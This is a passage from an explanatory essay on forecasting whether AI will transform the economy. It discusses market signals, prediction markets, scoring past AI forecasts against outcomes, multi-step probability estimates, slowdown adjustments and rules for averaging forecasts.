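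The bet could pay sooner if other investors changed their minds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 3% to 5%, a bond that makes a single payment at the end of the 30 years would lose 44% of its value. However, somebody who expects AI to transform the economy can also buy AI shares, and Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are already committing tens of billions of dollars based on such beliefs. These beliefs may affect the value of AI companies long before they affect bonds.

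Real rates near 3% are therefore moderate evidence against a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth within ten years. We can't use them to tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance, and they would be weaker evidence if Maresca's later model were right.

### What AI share prices can show

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and his co-authors give four reasons. Shares are worthless if everyone is dead. Governments might seize the profits of a transformative company, or its founders might have promised to give them away. The company that succeeds might not be publicly traded. And faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits.

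The last effect can be large enough to make shares fall. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, the Ramsey rule without any risk of death gives:

share price / yearly dividend = 1 / (*r* − *g*) = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1) × *g*)

With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, shares sell for 33 times dividends when growth is 2%, but for only 17 times when it is 5%. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price-dividend ratio instead. (Chow and his co-authors state this condition backwards in one sentence, but their numerical example is correct.) Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1.

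This concerns the average share, and AI companies could still do much better. But high profits don't require explosive growth. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, notes that AI firms could profit greatly from replacing workers at slightly lower cost.

Suppose AI companies earn $1 trillion a year in profit by doing existing work more cheaply, and the displaced workers find equally productive jobs. Output then rises by that $1 trillion plus what customers save. If customers save little, the gain is about 3% of American output, or 0.3 percentage points of growth a year if spread over ten years. At 25 times yearly profit, these companies would be worth $25 trillion.

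A technology can also transform the economy without making its owners rich. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) makes this point by asking whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. Investors may also buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI making them poorer, an idea that Andrews and Farboodi credit to Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). This demand could make the shares expensive even if the average investor thought a transformation unlikely.

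The spending boom doesn't require explosive growth either. The Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. To recover that sum over six years with a 10% return, companies would need about $1.7 trillion a year after running costs, roughly 1.5% of world output. AI would then be an enormous industry, but the economy could still be growing at its usual rate.

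AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

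Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. These worries point to lower profits and perhaps slower construction, so they deserve some weight in a forecast that depends on chips and money, but they have little to do with what AI can do. In the same weeks, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts earlier because of METR's study of Anthropic. Andrews and Farboodi likewise found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around model releases.

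### Prediction markets

Prediction markets avoid much of this guesswork because traders bet on the event itself. On a real-money exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and costs 20 cents has an implied probability of 20%, before fees. Manifold works similarly but uses play money, and its markets include one on the writer Freddie deBoer's wager about AI. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts and scores them for accuracy, without any trading.

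For events several years away, a real-money price can be very misleading because traders can't use the money they have staked in the meantime. Ordinary ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.07% in early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). At 5% interest, $1 paid in seven years is worth 71 cents today.

Suppose every trader considers an event 10% likely, and a contract on it pays $1 in seven years, which is worth 71 cents today. Traders would then pay at most 7 cents for "yes" and 64 cents for "no". Because "no" costs $1 minus the price of "yes", nobody would bet against the event until "yes" cost more than 36 cents. Any price between 7 and 36 cents could therefore last, even though all the traders agree on the odds. For a contract that resolves in one year, the range is only about 9.5 to 14 cents. Exchanges can narrow the range by paying interest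 on stakes, and traders who expect the price to move can sell early.

Play money removes the risk of real losses but gives people less reason to correct a bad price. Metaculus users don't lock up any money, though they may wait many years to find out whether a long-range forecast was right. Their forecasts seem to respond to news. Andrews and Farboodi found a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 between changes in the Metaculus date for AGI and changes in yields on bonds of ten years or more in the 15 trading days on either side of a model release. With windows twice as long, the correlation was much weaker and no longer statistically significant.

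Question wording matters as much on these sites as in surveys. Since autumn 2023, Metaculus has consistently put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which used a demanding definition of AGI, put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Even two Metaculus questions about similar milestones can move in opposite directions. In the periods around 13 of the model releases, the median date for AGI moved later, but the chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose around three of them and fell around only one.

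Few people forecast the events that matter most here. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus, but only 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year. With so few forecasters, a handful of enthusiasts or sceptics can move the median. Questions that resolve within a year or so, such as next year's productivity growth, tie up money for less time and give forecasters quicker feedback. Their prices are usually a better guide, though the forecaster still has to judge what a good or bad year implies for 2030.

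## Checking which forecasters have been right

By late 2026, enough forecasts about AI have reached their target dates to compare them with events. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Most also expected it to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and they have been right.

### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores:

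- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by claiming it is certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 0.101.

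Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen, about half of the events they give a 50% chance happen, and so on. Checking this takes dozens of questions, and good calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 60% of days, someone who predicts a 60% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

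Nobody can check the calibration of a forecaster who doesn't give probabilities. The State of AI Report made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were.

Numerical forecasts often come as a range that the forecaster thinks has a 50% chance of containing the answer. A standard rule for these is:

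score = width of the range + 4 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are again better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked for the best AI score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert's range was 23.3% to 41.3%. The answer, 40.7%, fell inside it, so the experts' score is the width of the range, 18. The public's range of 20% to 35% was narrower but missed by 5.7 points, for a score of 15 + 4 × 5.7, or 37.8.

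A forecast of a date also implies a probability for every earlier year, so scoring can begin before the date arrives. Suppose Clara gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and David gave it 5%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0025. But someone who had trusted them equally should now put only 61% on David's view, because Clara also thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive by then.

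### Forecasts and outcomes since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd made some of those forecasts himself as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table adds the panel's published figures and a survey by the AI Digest website, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

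| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Public 27%, panel experts 31%, AI Digest respondents 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Public 50%, panel experts 75%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Panel experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, panel experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
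| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists about 4% | 5.7% |

The largest miss was on FrontierMath, but the test itself changed. In June 2026 its makers released a version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't get credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. Todd says he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel's question was about the end of 2025, so his forecast was probably closer than he suggests.

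The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, soon after the panel's survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had expected that score in 2030. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, luck can easily move a score by ten points. The experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but not necessarily by five years.

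If the best models can now do seven-hour tasks 80% of the time, as estimated earlier, the panel's time-horizon forecast was too low by half and Todd's forecast of 6 hours was about right.

Todd's revenue forecast may have been too high. His median for the leading AI companies combined was $225 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI was at about $50 billion in late November, so the others would need about $175 billion combined to reach that figure. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September.

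The panel's forecast of AI use at work was too low partly because of the starting figure its members were shown. That figure was 2% of work hours for November 2024, but the researchers who produced it later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel's forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore meant that use would double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, use grew by about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth even though it underestimated the level. Even so, growth of 40% a year would take the share to about 30% by the end of 2030, well above the median expert's forecast of 18%.

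Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The AI Digest survey is an exception. Most of its 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too low on computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where they forecast 88% and the actual score was 80.9%.

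But even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### Older forecasts about AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the forecasters had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

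| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score, treating each as a yes-or-no event | 0.82 | 0.58 |

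Both groups would have done much better on these four events by answering 50% every time. However, all four events happened, and a list of only events that happened makes any cautious forecaster look inaccurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

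An earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions about AI that had answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, though Prieto found that chance could explain the difference.

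The olympiad was also the subject of a well-known bet. In late 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for an event for which their theories of AI progress gave different predictions. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress and gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps and gave it more than 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

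Yudkowsky won the bet, but both men had thought an AI winning gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky gave it about 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result should only about double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's theory. With probabilities that close, neither outcome could have revealed much. Christiano had separately given about 4% to AI solving the hardest problem, and both systems failed on that one.

AI researchers were much further off about original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier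 score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. He also wasn't sure that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to handle his uncertainty at the time.

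A forecast can also be far off because of one wrong input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model of when transformative AI would arrive, based on the computing power of the brain. In a later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and chip prices. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the figure turned out to be about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy gains.

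### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* has been graded twice by its own authors. The score for each quantity compares how fast it has changed with how fast it changed in the scenario, so 100% means exactly on pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. SWE-bench scores were far behind, with the best model rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Time horizons were either on pace or at 66% of it, depending on whether they are compared with the graph first published, which contained an error, or with the corrected version.

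The 65% figure depends on how the authors average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, gave a more favourable result, with events about a month behind the scenario.

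In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss. They calculate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

The score for how much AI speeds up AI research has been especially unstable. In February it was 17%, which one of the scenario's authors, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, called "more of an educated guess". The group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, and the AI Futures Project thinks this arguably made the score too harsh. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on the same measure. Research may well have accelerated, but a measure that changes this much in nine months is a poor basis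 for putting dates on AI progress.

The authors' largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest respondents also did. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026, which hasn't happened. It puts the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimate that the real gap at the end of 2025 was two months or less.

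On the whole this is a good record for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, and its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual rate. Daniel Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the essay a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, although one of his co-authors wrote that assessment. None of this tests the scenario's main claim, that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year, because that part is set in 2027.

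### Predictions that came too early

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have a long history of failure. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

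Company leaders' recent forecasts have been closer. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The share at Anthropic was above 90% in September 2026, 18 months later, but it is surely lower across the whole software industry. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that if leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's prediction just fits this rule if it applies only to Anthropic.

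The rule works less well for their larger claims. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. A year after that deadline, models prove famous conjectures but still do much of Epoch AI's work less well than ordinary staff. The deadline for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is close. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade.

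Forecasters of economic change can learn the most from Hinton's error. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals kept hiring them.

### Capabilities and the economy

People who expected AI to leave growth and employment nearly unchanged by 2026 have been right so far. American growth has stayed within its usual range, and the evidence that AI has raised productivity or eliminated jobs is still disputed. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

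Nearly everyone forecast ordinary growth in 2026, so it is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, though they sometimes cite it. Suppose someone who thinks explosive growth is likely by 2035 had given it a 2% chance of starting by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given it 0.1%. The absence of explosive growth then favours the sceptic by a factor of 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02. Ordinary growth in 2026 is strong evidence only against people who predicted that it would already have ended.

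Revenue and use come between AI capability and economic growth, so they should distinguish the two sides' forecasts sooner than growth will. Revenue has beaten almost every forecast, while use at work has grown more slowly than the panel thought it was predicting. Both could be true if a small number of heavy users, such as programmers, account for much of the spending. A forecaster could then have been right to expect both a boom for AI companies and slow change in most offices.

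### What the record implies for 2030

Forecasters' successes and failures since 2025 provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because most have a common cause. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench scores and time horizons all rose when companies learned to train reasoning models. Four independent events that each have a 10% chance will all happen once in 10,000 times, but if one breakthrough produces all four, they will happen together once in ten. Superforecasters who gave the tournament's four AI results low probabilities may therefore have been wrong about one thing instead of four.

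The choice of questions also favours people who expect fast progress. Researchers write a new benchmark when models score too well on the old one, and companies then train for it, so forecasters mostly answer questions about tests on which scores are about to rise. No popular benchmark measures whether AI can choose a good research direction or run a department for a year. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, similarly points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that AI's forecasting scores come mostly from short-term questions with plenty of data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* shows only that AI models and superforecasters are about level on those questions.

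Many of the graders have an interest in the result. Todd and *AI 2027* both graded their own forecasts, and both have argued publicly that AGI may come soon. They published enough detail for others to check, and Todd reports his worst miss, but they chose which forecasts to include. The Forecasting Research Institute's record is better in this respect because it wrote down its questions and everyone's answers in advance.

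Accuracy over a year or two has also been a poor guide to whose long-term view is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work, as Ege Erdil does.

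The record justifies moving a panel's dates for checkable skills, such as programming and mathematics, much earlier. The median expert's 2030 forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench both came true at least four years early. The same correction shouldn't extend to growth forecasts, because the panels have not underestimated the pace of economic change so far, and forecasters in these studies more often overestimated than underestimated how fast the physical world would change.

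## Combining the estimates into one probability

A forecaster's good record is a reason to trust their dates for capable AI over someone else's, but a date alone doesn't give the probability of transformation. The simplest way to estimate that probability is to multiply P(capability) by P(transformation given capability), leaving out the small chance of transformation without the capability.

### Two forecasters and two factors

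Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030 and, if it can, a 5% chance that it will transform the economy within a few years. A believer puts these at 70% and 30%. The sceptic's combined probability is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, and the believer's is 0.70 × 0.30, or 21%. Multiplying one person's first estimate by the other's second gives the other two figures in the table.

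| | 5% chance that transformation follows | 30% chance that transformation follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% chance of the capability | 0.75% | 4.5% |
| 70% chance of the capability | 3.5% | 21% |

The believer's total is 28 times the sceptic's. Their disagreement about capability contributes a factor of 4.7 and their disagreement about its effects a factor of 6, so neither could get close to the other's total by giving way on one point. (Splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts, as described earlier, does the same job for a large group.)

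The table also helps to explain cruxes, which are questions whose answers would move two disagreeing forecasters towards each other. Suppose both wait to see whether the capability arrives. The sceptic sees a 15% chance that it will, which would raise the believer's probability to 30%, and an 85% chance that it won't, which would lower it to about zero. So the sceptic expects the believer to end up at 4.5% on average. By the same reasoning, the believer expects the sceptic to end up at 3.5% on average.

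Each expects the other to move closer only because they disagree about how likely the capability is. If both had given it a 40% chance, neither would expect the news to move the other in any particular direction, however much it mattered. A good crux must therefore affect the final forecast and be something the two people predict differently.

Even resolving a good crux may leave them far apart. If the capability arrives, the sceptic's estimate will be 5% and the believer's 30%, a wider gap in percentage points than they started with. They would then need another crux about growth.

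### Ten steps to less than 1%

Some forecasters use many more than two factors. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the question into ten steps and give each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have succeeded. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

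| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself don't delay it past 2043 | 90% |
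| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

None of these probabilities looks extreme, but their product is very sensitive to all of them. Moving each one halfway to 100% (60% becomes 80%, 16% becomes 58% and so on) raises the product from 0.4% to 12%.

The statistician Nate Silver's well-known failed forecast of Donald Trump's chances had the same structure. In August 2015 Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he saw six stages ahead and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who passes four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the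 odds of passing the rest.

This effect can be large. Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the underlying problem is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. If the two are equally likely, each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. The correct probability that all five succeed is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 30%. After four successes the problem is almost certainly easy, so the fifth step has an 89% chance.

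Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem. In the discussion under the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they replied that their numbers were already conditional and that their unconditional estimates for some steps were far lower. They also expected that most wars or pandemics would not delay AI past 2043, so they said the last five rows are not the chances of avoiding such events.

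Their main critic, whom they address as Paul, had a different objection, which this reply doesn't answer. He thought most of the steps were quantities that can make up for one another. For example, very good algorithms can run on fewer chips, and a very capable AI can manage with clumsy robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1/32 instead of the correct 1/2.

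He also thought the 70% for war was really a correction to the date. Such a correction should be listed alongside factors that might bring the date forward, but the paper's last five rows contain only delays.

The authors defended their low total partly by saying that they had set a high bar, and that they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubled world output. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate for the growth bet, which could pay out while people still did much of the work. They also attributed the small product to uncertainty, since their individual estimates ranged from 16% to 95%. That defence is weak, because someone who is unsure about ten things and gives each a middling probability will get a tiny product whether or not the event is unlikely.

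Both sides agreed that their biggest crux was how fast AI would improve itself. METR has since found that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially, which supports Paul's view.

Events have tested some of the individual steps too:

- Algorithms and learning. Models now finish week-long software tasks and prove famous conjectures, so both estimates look too low for work that a computer can check. The authors expected learning from the physical world to be the bottleneck, and there is much less evidence about that.
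- Running costs. Paul read the paper as putting the brain's useful computing at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take thousands of today's best chips. Models do a week of programming with a small fraction of that. The 16% therefore looks much too low for office work, though "nearly all tasks" includes plenty of other work.
- Chips and power. Supply has grown quickly, but the limits expected before 2030 make 46% hard to judge.
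- Robots, wars, pandemics and depressions. Three and a half years out of twenty is too short a test.

Long lists can also make an event look too likely when they contain alternative routes to an outcome instead of required steps, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Six independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 74% chance that at least one works. But if all six depend on AI learning better judgement, they will tend to fail together, and the true probability could be close to 20%.

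Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and the two-factor identity is an example of it. Two or three factors are usually enough. With ten, the forecaster has to estimate the last one by imagining a world in which nine surprising things have already happened, which hardly anyone can do well.

### Putting a slowdown back in

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at least gave regulation its own number. Many forecasts simply assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues do this openly, because they think a forecast at full speed is more informative than one that also guesses how much governments will intervene. That is reasonable for people who want to influence those governments. Someone who wants a plain probability has to put the slowdown back:

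P(transformation) = P(slowdown) × P(transformation given slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(transformation given no slowdown)

Suppose the believer's 21% is the probability of transformation without a deliberate slowdown. If the believer sees a 40% chance of a slowdown, and a 5% chance of transformation if one happens, the total probability is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 21%, or 14.6%. Multiplying 21% by 0.6 would give 12.6%, which leaves out the chance of transformation despite a slowdown.

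If a forecast gives probabilities by date, a two-year delay means using the probability for two years earlier. Brendan Halstead's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, and a straight line between his earlier dates puts the chance by January 2028 at 30%. With a 40% chance of a two-year delay, his figure for January 2030 falls from 60% to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60%, or 48%.

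The size of the delay depends on its cause. If one company holds back for safety reasons, as Anthropic did in November, its rivals keep going. If the leading American company is still no more than two months ahead, as it seemed to be at the end of 2025, its holding back would delay the field very little.

Local opposition to data centres affects every company at once, but it works slowly. The State of AI Report notes that data centres became an American campaign issue in 2026 and that their critics won primaries. In November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Companies can build elsewhere, so opposition is more likely to raise costs than to stop construction. Even if it halved the growth in chips, the earlier projection of time horizons would slip by only about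 a year.

National laws could slow AI research more, and a treaty between the United States and China could slow it the most. But slower AI research need not prevent fast economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's group in which the two countries verifiably ban runaway self-improvement and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, yet the economy still roughly doubles every year until then. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, but it shows how a treaty could delay superintelligence by a decade without making the growth bet's threshold any harder to reach.

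Slowdowns also become more likely as AI becomes more capable. A government has much more reason to act if AI is causing mass unemployment among office workers than if voters mostly use it to write emails. The probability of a slowdown should therefore be higher in scenarios where the capability arrives. A forecaster who uses the average across all scenarios will overestimate the chance of transformation.

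Forecasters can also easily count a slowdown twice. Scott Alexander's estimates of the diffusion gap and the 10% chance suggested earlier for a 15% jump in output given capable AI already include regulation, so neither needs adjusting again for the same laws. Bettors can avoid some of this arithmetic with a clause that voids the bet if a pause happens.

### Averaging several forecasts

A forecaster who has collected other people's probabilities needs a rule for combining them. The median is the middle one, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. A third rule averages the log odds:

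log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose five people put the probability of transformation at 0.01%, 0.75%, 5%, 21% and 60%. To combine these estimates, the forecaster converts each one to log odds, takes the mean and converts it back to a probability.

| Rule | All five | Without the 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | 13% |
| Mean | 17% | 22% |
| Mean of log odds | 2.7% | 10% |

Different ways of averaging all five estimates give results that differ by a factor of more than six. The 60% estimate has the most influence on the mean, while the 0.01% estimate has the most on the log-odds average. Raising the 0.01% estimate to 0.1% would increase the log-odds average from 2.7% to 4.2% but hardly change the mean.

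*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean of the probabilities. In its example, three experts forecast which one of A, B and C will happen. Each expert gives a different option 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log odds gives each option 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% even though one of them must happen. The mean gives each option a third. The mean is also correct if exactly one of the experts has a sound model and nobody knows which.

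Commenters gave some good counterexamples. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Another commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later tend to have better information and more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds beats the mean in this simulation. Commenters also reported that log odds and medians have done better than means on real forecasting questions, though most of those questions resolve soon and have many precedents.

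All these rules assume that the experts draw on much the same evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each move to 25% after finding independent evidence, someone who trusts them both should go to 10%, lower than either estimate.

For explosive growth, the mean seems the better default, because the forecasters disagree mainly about which model of the economy is right, and at most one of those models can be right. Lifland and colleagues follow the same logic when they combine their three methods for dating the Automated Coder in a weighted mixture. Halstead then cut the model's 70% for January 2030 to 60% because he thought it too confident. A serious weakness of the mean here is that one careless enthusiast can raise it a lot. When the mean is several times the median, as in the table, it is worth asking the highest and lowest forecasters for their reasons before averaging.

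People combining their forecasts should average their total probabilities, not the separate factors. The sceptic's and the believer's factors average 42.5% and 17.5%, which multiply to 7.4%, but their total probabilities average 10.9%. The first figure is lower because averaging each factor separately discards the fact that the person who expects capable AI also expects it to have large effects.

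A single probability also doesn't show how much the forecaster doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die with a star on one side and three other sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET suggests reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. A forecaster can report two figures for transformation, such as 2% and 15%, and decline any bet whose implied probability falls between them. Someone who has to choose a side still needs a single number.

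### Updating on new evidence

The combined probability is only a starting point for the next piece of news. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

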